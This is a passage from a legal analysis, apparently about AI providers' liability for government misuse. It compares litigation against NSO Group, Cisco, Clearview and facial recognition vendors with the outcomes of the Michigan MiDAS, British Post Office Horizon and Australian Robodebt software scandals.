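The provider can't easily protect itself through the contract, because the agency generally isn't allowed to promise an open-ended indemnity. The provider can ask for the legal opinion behind the program, but the government may refuse to show it. A provider that hosts the model may also see enough of the requests to suspect that the searches are illegal. If it then keeps the model running, it can't later claim that it had no idea.

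## What happened to surveillance companies whose government customers did harm?

Companies that sell spyware and facial recognition software have long argued that their government customers, not they, decided whom to hack, watch or arrest. Some kept running their products after the sale, while others left that to the customer. How much control a company kept partly explains how it fared in court, but who sued and under which law often mattered more.

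### NSO kept working after the sale

NSO Group, an Israeli company, licenses spyware called Pegasus to governments. Once Pegasus is on a phone, it can copy messages, track the owner and switch on the microphone and camera. In 2019, Pegasus was used to target about 1,400 phones and other devices through the messaging service WhatsApp. WhatsApp and its owner, Facebook (now Meta), sued NSO that October.

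NSO argued that it had acted as an agent of foreign governments and so shared their *foreign sovereign immunity*, which generally protects foreign states from suits in American courts. In *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited*, Judge Forrest (2021) rejected this argument for the Ninth Circuit. A 1976 statute determines which organizations have this immunity, and it covers only foreign states and bodies that belong to them. NSO is a private company, so it did not qualify, whatever its customers did with Pegasus. The Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal in January 2023.

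GEO Group later failed similarly when it tried to appeal early by claiming the American government's immunity. Other courts may be more willing to grant immunity to companies that work for foreign governments. In *Butters v. Vance International* (2000), the federal appeals court in Richmond gave an American security company immunity for following Saudi orders, though Forrest doubted how much of that decision still holds.

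NSO told the Ninth Circuit that it only advised customers and helped them set up Pegasus, which they operated themselves. Later testimony suggested that it did much more. The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses* quotes WhatsApp's court filings, in which a former employee of an NSO affiliate said that a customer only had to enter a phone number and press "Install". According to the filings, an NSO executive testified that the company supplied the WhatsApp accounts and controlled the servers that planted Pegasus and delivered the stolen data. Yaron Shohat, now NSO's chief executive, said that installation through WhatsApp was "a matter for NSO and the system to take care of".

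WhatsApp's lawyers chose these passages, and NSO maintains that only its clients operate the system and that its staff cannot see what those clients collect. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a customer can choose every target while NSO runs the technology that reaches it. Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026), which draws on NSO training material disclosed in the lawsuit, also concludes that spyware vendors play a key and continuing role in keeping such systems running. Vendors probably have little choice but to stay involved, because phone makers and WhatsApp keep fixing the flaws that spyware depends on.

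In December 2024, Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found NSO liable in *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (2024) without having to decide who had operated Pegasus. NSO had argued that its government clients, not NSO, obtained any information. Hamilton answered that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, also covers anyone who conspires with the hacker. She found sufficient proof of intent in NSO's redesign of Pegasus to avoid detection after WhatsApp fixed a flaw. She also found that NSO had broken WhatsApp's terms of service by taking the app apart to learn how it worked.

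NSO's secrecy hurt its defense. The company made some of the Pegasus code available, but only to Israeli citizens in Israel. As a penalty, Judge Hamilton treated NSO's use of WhatsApp's California servers as deliberate, which supported her conclusion that a California court could hear the case.

### From $167 million to $4 million

In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation, the full amount WhatsApp had asked for, and $167,254,000 in punitive damages. That October, Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, according to MLex's *US judge issues permanent injunction against NSO, cuts damages in spyware case* (2025). That was nine times the compensation, the most she thought the law allowed. According to Courthouse News, she said she lacked a sufficient basis to call NSO's behavior "particularly egregious".

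The final judgment was for $4,447,190, less than the $6.8 million NSO had charged for its most expensive one-year license that included the WhatsApp attack. An expert witness put NSO's 2019 revenue at at least $31 million. A company that expected to lose such a case every year could treat the damages as a business cost.

The compensation covered WhatsApp's own losses, about $318 for each targeted device, and none of it was for the devices' owners. Hamilton had also excluded evidence of the owners' identities and occupations, so the jury could not consider that some were journalists and activists.

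The injunction was a bigger threat to NSO. In *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Hamilton permanently barred the company from targeting WhatsApp, although NSO said this could "force NSO out of business". She reasoned that WhatsApp sells privacy, so secretly reading its users' messages harms WhatsApp too. But the order does not bind foreign governments, which were not parties to the case, or protect Facebook or Instagram users, according to Wombatech's *NSO permanently barred from targeting WhatsApp users with Pegasus spyware* (2025).

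Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal, partly because NSO had not shown that it was likely to win (Mealey's, *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit*, 2025). NSO is asking the Ninth Circuit to overturn the liability ruling, the injunction and the damages (Knight First Amendment Institute, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, 2026). In August 2026 it filed a reply brief that also challenged an award of legal fees (MLex, *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation*, 2026).

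Enforcing the injunction has been difficult. In June 2026, WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, citing 23 new accounts that a Meta investigator had linked to NSO testing. She refused on October 16 because WhatsApp had not offered "clear and convincing evidence" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). WhatsApp had held back details of how it found the accounts, fearing that spyware companies would learn to avoid detection. Apple dropped its suit against NSO in 2024 over a similar fear.

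### The people NSO's customers spied on

Journalists at the Salvadoran news organization El Faro sued NSO in California in 2022, alleging at least 226 Pegasus infections among El Faro's employees in about a year and a half. The Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represent the journalists, says in *Dada v. NSO Group* that they wanted NSO to name the client behind the attacks and to return and then delete what it had taken.

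A judge dismissed the journalists' suit against the spyware manufacturer NSO Group in March 2024, ruling that the events were "entirely foreign". The Ninth Circuit overturned that decision in July 2025, with one judge dissenting. On September 30, 2026, the trial court dismissed the case again, this time for lack of *personal jurisdiction*, meaning NSO had too little connection with the place where the court sits. The journalists plan to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

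American courts had also dismissed suits by a Dutch citizen living in the Caribbean and by the Egyptian widow of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Hamilton thought the main difference was that WhatsApp and Facebook were American companies based in California. Evidence in their case showed that Pegasus code had passed through California servers 43 times in May 2019. That helped WhatsApp get a trial, while El Faro's journalists, with 226 alleged infections, are still trying to get one.

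### Cisco and the missing right to sue

NSO lost partly because a hacking statute covered what it did, while Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, won because the people suing it had no such statute to rely on.

Members of Falun Gong, a Chinese spiritual movement, sued Cisco in 2011. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* reports their allegations that Cisco developed customized "Golden Shield" software in California and sold it to the Chinese authorities, who used it to find, arrest and torture thousands of Falun Gong members. The article's writer had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supported Cisco, describes the same business as the lawful sale of networking products that Commerce Department rules permitted.

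The Supreme Court did not have to decide which description was right. The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over wrongs that violate international law. The statute does not list those wrongs, but in *Sosa*, the 2004 case about the doctor abducted from Mexico, the Court had suggested that judges might occasionally recognize new ones.

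On June 23, 2026, in *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, the Court ruled six to three that they may not. Justice Barrett wrote that the Court would "close the door" that *Sosa* had left open, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* (2026) reports. One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. The Court held that the act does not let victims sue people who only aided and abetted torture, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026). The decision reversed a 2023 Ninth Circuit ruling that had let part of the suit proceed.

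In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor accused the majority of again using the separation of powers to justify overturning precedent. She thought the decision severely limited, or perhaps ended, any real chance of holding Americans liable for complicity in crimes such as torture and genocide, according to the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Cisco Systems v. Doe* (2026).

The majority reasonably worries that suits like this one can disrupt foreign relations, which judges are poorly placed to manage. But the Court created the *Boyle* defense without waiting for Congress. Together, *Boyle* and *Cisco* mean that judges may create a defense for suppliers but not a new claim against suppliers for violating international law.

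Victims can still bring some claims. A torture victim can use the 1991 act to sue the individual who carried out or ordered the torture, but not a company. Under a separate antiterrorism law, Americans injured by certain terrorist groups can sue those who knowingly gave substantial help. If a supplier breaks into computers, hacking law applies, as it did to NSO. Foreign victims can also try an ordinary negligence claim under state or foreign law. They would have to show that the supplier owed a duty of care to strangers abroad, and after 15 years, time limits would probably defeat new claims over the events in *Cisco*. Congress could also pass a law creating the claim that the Court declined to create.

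### Facial recognition arrests: the public pays

When American police arrest the wrong person after a facial recognition match, the software company usually isn't sued.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 over a 2018 theft of watches from a store, after facial recognition software wrongly flagged his driver's license photo as a likely match for a man on the security video. Williams sued the city and its police, not the software suppliers. His suit alleged that the detective had misled the judge who issued the warrant by leaving out important facts, and that Detroit had no policy on facial recognition and did not train officers in its dangers, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

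The two sides settled on June 28, 2024. Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, according to Insurance Journal's *Detroit Agrees to $300K Settlement in Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation Case* (2024), and to change how its police use the technology. The police must also review their facial recognition cases from 2017 to 2023 and tell a prosecutor about any arrest made without independent evidence, Fortune (2024) reported. The review could find people who never sued. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, told Fortune that people charged after a match and a lineup often face heavy pressure to plead guilty.

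Later cases follow the same pattern. Randal Reid, a Georgia man, spent nearly a week in jail because of a false match in Louisiana. The Jefferson Parish sheriff's office agreed to pay him $200,000, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. In June 2026 Robert Dillon sued a Florida police department and two sheriff's offices, alleging that police had relied on a false match and concealed evidence that he could not have committed the crime (ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026)). Osorio's suit in Kentucky is also about how police used a match.

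In Dillon's case, a public agency did much of what an integrator would do. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, one of the defendants, operates the statewide system that misidentified Dillon, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*. The company Idemia made the algorithms, which gave the match a similarity score of 93 percent, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Dillon did not sue Idemia.

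Suppose a facial recognition algorithm gives a stranger a similarity score of 93 percent or higher once in every million comparisons. If police search 10 million photos for a thief who isn't in the database, they will get about ten matches that high, all of them innocent people. A score of 93 percent therefore does not mean a 93 percent chance that two photos show the same person. Vendors should understand this far better than detectives do, so a vendor that shows the score without explaining it might deserve some of the blame.

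Victims have practical reasons to leave the vendor out of the suit. The vendor can say that it supplied a lead and that police were supposed to investigate, and it is hard to sue a company under section 1983 unless it acted with the government's authority. To prove that the algorithm was defective, a victim would also need an expert and the vendor's test results. It is much easier to prove that the warrant application was false, and cities and sheriff's offices can usually pay damages.

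### Clearview and the contractor exemption

Clearview AI copied billions of photos from the internet and built a searchable database of the faces, which it runs for its customers. It therefore has more control than a company that sells an algorithm for police to run. Louisiana police reportedly used Clearview to find the false match for Reid, but the lawsuits that cost the company most came from people who objected to being in its database.

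They relied on Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires private companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, without proving any other loss. The act does not apply to state and local agencies, or to contractors while they are working for those agencies.

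Whether the exemption covers Clearview depends on what counts as working for an agency. If an Illinois police force hired a company to scan the faces in the force's mugshots, the exemption would clearly apply. But Clearview collected its photos on its own initiative, before any particular agency asked for a search, and it also sold access to private businesses. People in the database could therefore argue that Clearview broke the law before it started working for an agency. The exemption's text also mentions only state and local government, so a federal contractor could not easily rely on it.

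After people began suing it in 2020, Clearview told a federal court that it would stop serving private customers and close its Illinois accounts. Serving only government agencies brought the company closer to qualifying for the statute's exemption but did not change how it had collected the photos. In 2022, to settle a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union, it agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide, and to any police force in Illinois for five years. The exemption might otherwise have allowed the police sales. Clearview could still sell to federal agencies and to police in other states.

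In March 2025, a federal judge approved a separate settlement for people whose faces were in Clearview's database. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the victims received a claim to 23 percent of the company's value, worth an estimated $52 million at the time. The victims therefore have a financial interest in Clearview selling more searches to the police.

### Criminal charges in France and Greece

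French criminal law already punishes people who knowingly help others commit a crime, so French prosecutors and judges did not need a new civil claim like the one the plaintiffs wanted in *Cisco*. Human rights groups accused the French company Amesys of complicity in torture for supplying surveillance equipment to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. In 2017 they filed another complaint, over sales to Egypt by what had become Nexa Technologies. The second complaint followed a French magazine report that Amesys had changed its name and shareholders to sell to Egypt's new government, according to *Surveillance and torture in Egypt and Libya* by FIDH, one of the groups that complained.

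Investigating judges charged executives of both companies in June 2021, and the inquiry later extended to sales to Saudi Arabia, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Surveillance and torture in Egypt & Libya*. A charge at this stage of a French case means that a judge has found serious evidence, but a trial may not follow. In late 2022 a Paris appeals court upheld the charges over Libya, but in the Egyptian case it gave Nexa and its executives a status between witness and suspect. By then the Libyan case was 11 years old and had not reached trial.

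In February 2026 an Athens court convicted four people connected to the surveillance group Intellexa and its business partners, including Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian. The court sentenced them to prison but suspended the sentences while they appeal. Intellexa sold spyware called Predator, which its users aimed at Greek journalists and politicians. In 2024 a senior prosecutor charged the four but cleared the Greek intelligence service of using Predator.

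The court punished people who supplied the spyware, but no official was on trial with them for ordering its use. Company material leaked in 2025 suggested Intellexa's staff could connect remotely to customers' systems. If so, Intellexa had even less reason than an ordinary software seller to call itself a mere supplier.

### Control, legal claims and payment

The table compares the main cases. The descriptions of NSO's, Cisco's and Intellexa's control rely partly on allegations or leaked material.

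| Company | Control kept after the sale | Legal theory | Outcome | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSO, sued by WhatsApp | High; ran the servers and kept redesigning the attack | Hacking laws and breach of contract | Liable; injunction; appeal pending | NSO owes WhatsApp $4.4 million |
| NSO, sued by El Faro journalists | High | Hacking laws | Dismissed; journalists plan to appeal | Nobody |
| Cisco | Disputed; allegedly customized the system for China | Aiding violations of international law | Supreme Court ruled for Cisco | Nobody |
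| Software suppliers in Williams's and Dillon's cases | Low; public agencies ran the searches | Civil rights claims against police, none against suppliers | Williams settled; Dillon's suit is recent | Detroit paid Williams |
| Clearview | High; runs the database | Illinois biometric privacy law | Settlements | Clearview, through a share of its value |
| Amesys and Nexa | Not established in court | Complicity in torture, and in enforced disappearances in Egypt | Libya charges upheld in 2022; Nexa no longer charged | Nobody, as of late 2022 |
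| Intellexa | Apparently high; staff could reportedly connect remotely | Criminal privacy and hacking offenses | Four people convicted; appeals pending | Nobody yet; prison sentences suspended |

NSO could easily win one case and lose another with the same control over the same product. Control mattered most as evidence. NSO left a record of what it knew and intended when it ran servers and redesigned Pegasus, and Clearview could hardly deny that it had built its own database. A supplier that hands over its product leaves less evidence of this kind, even if the product is just as harmful.

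### How far do these cases apply to AI models?

The comparison works best for a model the provider hosts. A provider that runs the computers and keeps adjusting the model for an agency would have trouble persuading a court that the agency alone operated it. A provider that delivers a finished model, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov, is more like Idemia, whose algorithms ran on a sheriff's system. Such a provider may be less responsible for what happens after delivery, but it is still responsible for what it built.

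Pegasus exists to break into phones, so NSO could not plausibly claim surprise that customers used it that way. A general-purpose model can draft letters, summarize files and pick out people to investigate, so a provider does not conspire to evict people merely by selling one to a benefits agency. An integrator that builds a system specifically to find a certain group of people may be in a different position. A provider would also come closer to NSO's position if it removed a safeguard to let a particular surveillance program run.

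NSO and Cisco also sold to foreign governments, and most of their alleged victims lived abroad. Someone harmed by an American agency in the United States would rarely have El Faro's trouble finding a court that can hear the case, but the supplier may be able to use the *Yearsley* or *Boyle* defense. The facial recognition cases are closer to this situation because American police made the arrests, but no court in those cases had to decide what the vendor owed.

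WhatsApp's victory over NSO would be hard to repeat, mainly because WhatsApp is a wealthy company. It had engineers who noticed the attack, servers that NSO had misused, and enough money for years of litigation. A benefits recipient has none of these. Reading a pay record with the agency's permission is also not hacking, so the recipient would have to rely on negligence or product liability law.

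A company that sued a supplier to the American government might not succeed as WhatsApp did against NSO. The federal hacking law does not prohibit lawfully authorized investigations or intelligence activity by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies. NSO made no initial showing that this exception covered any of the targets in its case, but a provider whose model an American agency used to break into phones might well be able to make one if the agency had acted lawfully.

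## Who paid when faulty government software harmed the public?

The benefits example has closer precedents than spyware. In Michigan, Britain and Australia, public bodies relied on faulty software and wrongly accused thousands of people of taking money. None of the systems used a language model, but the cases show who pays when an agency acts on a software error.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

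Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with the benefits people claimed, and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose records didn't match. If the person did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by mail, MiDAS classified the case as fraud. It did the same if they picked certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also said they had not meant to give false information.

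The agency then used MiDAS to demand the money back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and to intercept the tax refunds of people who didn't pay. If the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency took part of their wages. It told one woman, Patti Jo Cahoo, that she owed $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties. Many people found out about the demands only after the deadline to appeal had passed.

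The agency also used *income spreading*, averaging a person's earnings over a period without finding out when they earned the money. According to one notice, Khadija Cole had received exactly $733.45 in wages every week for almost three months. Averaging can make someone who lost their job in April appear to be still working in June. The missing pay period in the benefits example causes a similar error, making a yearly wage look like a monthly one.

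Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud by mid-2015, and that a state review of some of them found that 93 percent were wrong. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) credits that figure to the state's Auditor General, but the news site Bridge Michigan attributes it to the agency's internal review. The auditor found that only 8 percent of fraud findings survived an appeal, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Neither number is a reliable error rate for the whole system, because the review covered only some cases and people with a strong case are more likely to appeal.

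The state's final review is better evidence. It covered 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The state reversed 85 percent of the fraud findings that the computer had made alone and 44 percent of those that an investigator had also handled. The business group SBAM puts the total at 43,928 reversals, or about 70 percent. In most of the reversed cases, the person had received too much money but had not tried to cheat. Investigators may have handled different kinds of cases than the computer handled alone, so the gap between the two rates doesn't show how much they helped, but they missed thousands of mistakes.

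FAST Enterprises, a software company, built MiDAS by adapting its commercial product. The agency wrote the rules for deciding who had committed fraud, and FAST coded them. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, helped write the request for bids and managed the project. CSG advised the agency to have an examiner review the computer's decisions, but the request for bids required a system that could decide cases "without staff intervention". CSG also recommended income spreading and urged the agency to change a culture in which staff thought fraud findings were too harsh.

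Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that his recommendations against the fraud rules "went unheeded", according to a ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The director turned off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff warned that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. The next month, she told the U.S. Department of Labor that the practice had been legal. The court thought that CSG should have noticed the problem while monitoring the system, and that it certainly knew by June 2015, when the Auditor General published a critical report.

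### The state pays $20 million

Grant Bauserman and others sued Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency in a Michigan court in 2015. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people can get damages from the state for violations of the Michigan constitution, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). Under *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), damages are available unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* adds that the state cannot use governmental immunity as a defense to such claims. In *Chilicky*, by contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court had refused damages to people who wrongly lost federal disability benefits.

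Michigan settled three months later for $20 million. A judge approved the settlement in January 2024, nearly nine years after the suit began, Bridge Michigan (2024) reported. About 3,200 people shared the money, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees, and their lawyer said all of them would recover more than they had lost. The legislature had set the money aside in 2022, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), so Michigan taxpayers paid.

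The agency once estimated that MiDAS had affected up to 40,000 people, so most got nothing from the settlement. Under Michigan law, people had to give notice of a claim within six months of the state first taking their money, which probably excluded many of them. Some benefited from a separate federal suit. It sought no damages, but it led the state to review old cases and, as WKAR (2017) reported, to promise better notice. After its reviews, the state said it was refunding $20.8 million.

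The state had also profited from the accusations. A fund that collects penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature used $10 million of it to balance the budget.

### The software companies pay $180,000

In 2017, Cahoo and four others sued three companies and 19 agency employees in federal court. They dropped their claim against one company, SAS Institute, whose software helped the agency choose which cases to investigate. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) that SAS's software went live in June 2015, after the agency had decided all five plaintiffs' cases.

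FAST and CSG argued that the agency alone had caused the harm. Judge David Lawson refused to dismiss the claims against them, because a company can be responsible for what an agency does with its work if the company could have foreseen it. Lawson found FAST's argument stronger than CSG's, since FAST apparently had little control over the agency's policies. But FAST had promised that its system would comply with the law, and witnesses disagreed about whether its staff had helped write the faulty notices. FAST also argued that a computer system is not a "person" that can be sued. An appeals court had observed that "MiDAS did not create itself" when it rejected that argument earlier in the same case.

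These rulings meant only that a jury could hear the case. Lawson had also refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone MiDAS had accused, and had dismissed one of the five plaintiffs, so the companies faced claims from four people.

Those claims then got weaker. In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and nearby states, gave qualified immunity to the two officials still in the case. According to the opinion in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the evidence showed that the agency had sent each of the four people notices and offered an appeal months or years before it took any money, and no earlier decision had clearly established that this was unconstitutional. The ruling did not cover the companies, but a jury might still have decided that the notices were good enough.

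The companies settled in January 2024 (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). They paid $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*, or $45,000 each if the four plaintiffs split it evenly. Both companies said they would have won at trial. FAST also said the plaintiffs had conceded that it was not responsible for any of the harm, though no jury decided whether it was.

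Michigan had paid FAST more than $51 million since 2011, according to the Sugar Law Center's *He took down Michigan’s unemployment system. Now, he’s struggling to fix it*. Paying $45,000 to each of the 3,200 people in the state settlement would have cost the companies $144 million, so keeping the number of claimants in their case small probably saved them more than any argument about who was responsible.

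### When does a company count as the state?

Cahoo sued under section 1983, which makes a private company liable only if it counts as a state actor. A government contract alone does not make a company a state actor, even if it brings in nearly all of the company's revenue. When employees of the jam maker Smucker's challenged a vaccine requirement for federal contractors, the Sixth Circuit held that the company was not a government actor because "making jam is simply not a government function" (quoted in Bradley, *Smucker’s Out of a Jam*, 2023).

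A company can become a state actor if it does something that traditionally only governments do, such as running elections, if the state forces it to act, or if it and the state are so entwined in the conduct at issue that it is hard to tell them apart. In January 2022, Judge Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* that FAST and CSG met the last test because their employees worked beside agency staff, used state email addresses and answered to a state manager.

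An integrator that spends two years in a state agency's offices could easily meet this test, but a provider that sells the same model to every customer and never visits the agency probably could not.

Courts often deny qualified immunity to private contractors, even those that count as state actors. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the Supreme Court denied it to guards at a private prison in Tennessee. Officials get this immunity partly so that fear of lawsuits doesn't make them timid. The Court thought competition would solve this problem for a private company, because an operator whose guards are too timid can lose its contract to a rival. The company can also buy insurance and pay its guards more to offset the risk of being sued.

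The Court limited its decision to a large, for-profit company that worked with little government supervision. In *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012), it granted the immunity to Steve Filarsky, a private lawyer whom a California city had hired to help investigate a firefighter it suspected of faking an illness. Filarsky worked closely with city employees who had immunity, and the Court did not want to leave him facing the lawsuit alone.

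Under these rulings, the evidence that makes an integrator a state actor could also help it claim immunity. An integrator that shares offices with agency staff and reports to a state manager looks more like Filarsky than like the prison company. Lawson nevertheless applied the Sixth Circuit's usual rule, which gives private parties only a narrower good-faith defense. FAST could not use that defense, because Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims, and the right to proper notice was decades old.

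The Sixth Circuit has since made the law less clear. In *DeLanis v. Metro. Gov't of Nashville & Davidson Cnty*, a law firm that had fired a lawyer under pressure from a city councilman got qualified immunity, although one judge objected that this protection is for individual officials and not for companies, according to Casemine's *Qualified Immunity for Government's Outside Counsel*. In another case, the same court doubted that a private university's police officers could claim this immunity, the lawyer Okiishi reports.

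### Should AI vendors be treated as state actors?

Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz argued in *AI Systems as State Actors* (2019) that courts should treat more AI vendors the way Lawson treated FAST. When someone challenges an automated decision, officials often say they don't understand the system, and the vendor says it is a private company with no constitutional duties. A state can therefore weaken people's rights by buying a decision process it would have had to justify if it had built it itself.

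Crawford and Schultz think that AI differs from ordinary office software because it can supply the reasoning behind a decision. A word processor prints the letter that cuts someone's benefits, while an AI system may determine that the benefits should be cut. If vendors could be liable for constitutional violations, they would have a reason to check for them before selling the system.

The proposal would not help the recipient in the benefits example. Section 1983 does not cover federal agencies, and the Supreme Court held in *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001) that people cannot bring a *Bivens* claim against a private company working for one. Even in a suit against a state's contractor, the recipient would have to prove more than negligence. In *Daniels v. Williams* (1986), a prisoner slipped on a pillow that a deputy had left on the stairs, and the Court held that such negligence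 does not violate the right to due process. Losing a pay period between two pieces of software is the same kind of mistake, so ordinary injury law is a better fit.

The proposal also risks holding a vendor responsible for choices the agency made. Michigan's agency wrote the rule that treated a failure to respond as fraud, and a provider of a general-purpose model would know even less about such a rule than FAST did. The case for the proposal is strongest for a company that designs a system for one kind of government decision, since it can find out what notice and hearings the law requires. The companies in *Cahoo* counted as state actors, but the four plaintiffs still got only $180,000 after almost seven years.

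### Horizon and the British Post Office

The main fault at the British Post Office was in software that the people accused could not inspect, unlike the main fault in Michigan, which was a rule anyone could read. The Post Office, which the government owns, began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. ICL, a British subsidiary of the Japanese company Fujitsu, built the system, and Fujitsu has run it since. Errors in Horizon made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office held its subpostmasters, the mostly self-employed managers of local branches, responsible for the shortfalls.

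Fujitsu knew about many of the errors and logged them. In December 2019, a High Court judge found in *Bates v Post Office* that Fujitsu staff could also insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office had denied for years that this was possible. If subpostmasters had known, they could have argued that someone else might have caused the shortfalls.

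Companies in England can bring criminal cases themselves, and the Post Office prosecuted more than 700 people. Other authorities prosecuted several hundred more. Fujitsu did not decide whom to prosecute, but it supplied data for these cases, and its employees testified that Horizon was reliable. One of them gave evidence against Seema Misra, whom a court sent to prison in 2010 while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute.

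A public inquiry under Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could produce false shortfalls, yet the Post Office maintained that the data was always accurate. It also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal, and criticized the Post Office for being needlessly adversarial about compensation. It left detailed findings on who was to blame to later volumes.

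The Post Office paid the first compensation in 2019, when it settled with 555 subpostmasters for £57.75 million. Lawyers and the investors who funded the case took most of it, leaving the subpostmasters roughly £20,000 each. The government later set up several compensation schemes, which had paid more than £1 billion to more than 7,000 people by mid-2025. It had budgeted £1.8 billion in total.

In January 2024 Paul Patterson, Fujitsu's head of European operations, told Parliament that the company had a "moral obligation" to contribute to the compensation, though a court could not enforce such an obligation. Fujitsu also said it would not bid for new government work during the inquiry unless an existing customer asked. By the end of 2025, it had not paid anything or named a sum, saying it would wait for the inquiry to finish. Lee Castleton, a former subpostmaster, sued both Fujitsu and the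 Post Office in 2025. The Post Office had bankrupted him after winning a case over a shortfall of about £26,000.

### Robodebt, a scheme with no vendor to blame

Australia's government designed its own faulty system. Under the Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, its welfare department took a person's yearly income from tax records and averaged it over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost their job and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging made it look as if they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the months when they earned nothing. The department sent them a bill unless they could prove otherwise, sometimes with pay slips from years earlier.

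Private debt collectors chased some of the money, but no company devised the method. A public inquiry found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. Officials went ahead anyway and did not tell the ministers who approved the scheme everything they knew. The scheme wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it.

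In a test case in November 2019, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. It agreed to refund what it had collected, cancel the other debts and pay A$112 million in compensation, and a court approved that settlement in 2021. The victims' lawyers later reopened the case because of the public inquiry's evidence about what officials had known. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

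### Who paid, and who could have prevented the harm?

| | MiDAS | Horizon | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who built it | FAST, using the agency's rules; CSG managed the project | ICL, owned by Fujitsu | The Australian government |
| Who knew of the errors | An agency lawyer and other staff; CSG by June 2015 at the latest | Fujitsu and Post Office employees | Government lawyers and officials |
| Who made the decisions | The agency, often with no person involved | The Post Office, as employer or contracting party and prosecutor; courts convicted | The welfare department |
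| Who paid | Michigan: $20 million plus refunds; FAST and CSG: $180,000 | The Post Office and the British government: over £1 billion; Fujitsu: nothing by the end of 2025 | The Australian government: A$587 million plus refunds |

In all three cases, the victims had to hand over money before anyone had established that they owed it. Public funds later covered nearly all the compensation. Michigan's settlement came about ten years after MiDAS started. Australia began refunds within five years, but the larger compensation payment took another five. The subpostmasters' first group settlement came about twenty years after the Post Office began installing Horizon. Many subpostmasters who had been convicted waited longer for full compensation, until the courts or Parliament had overturned their convictions.

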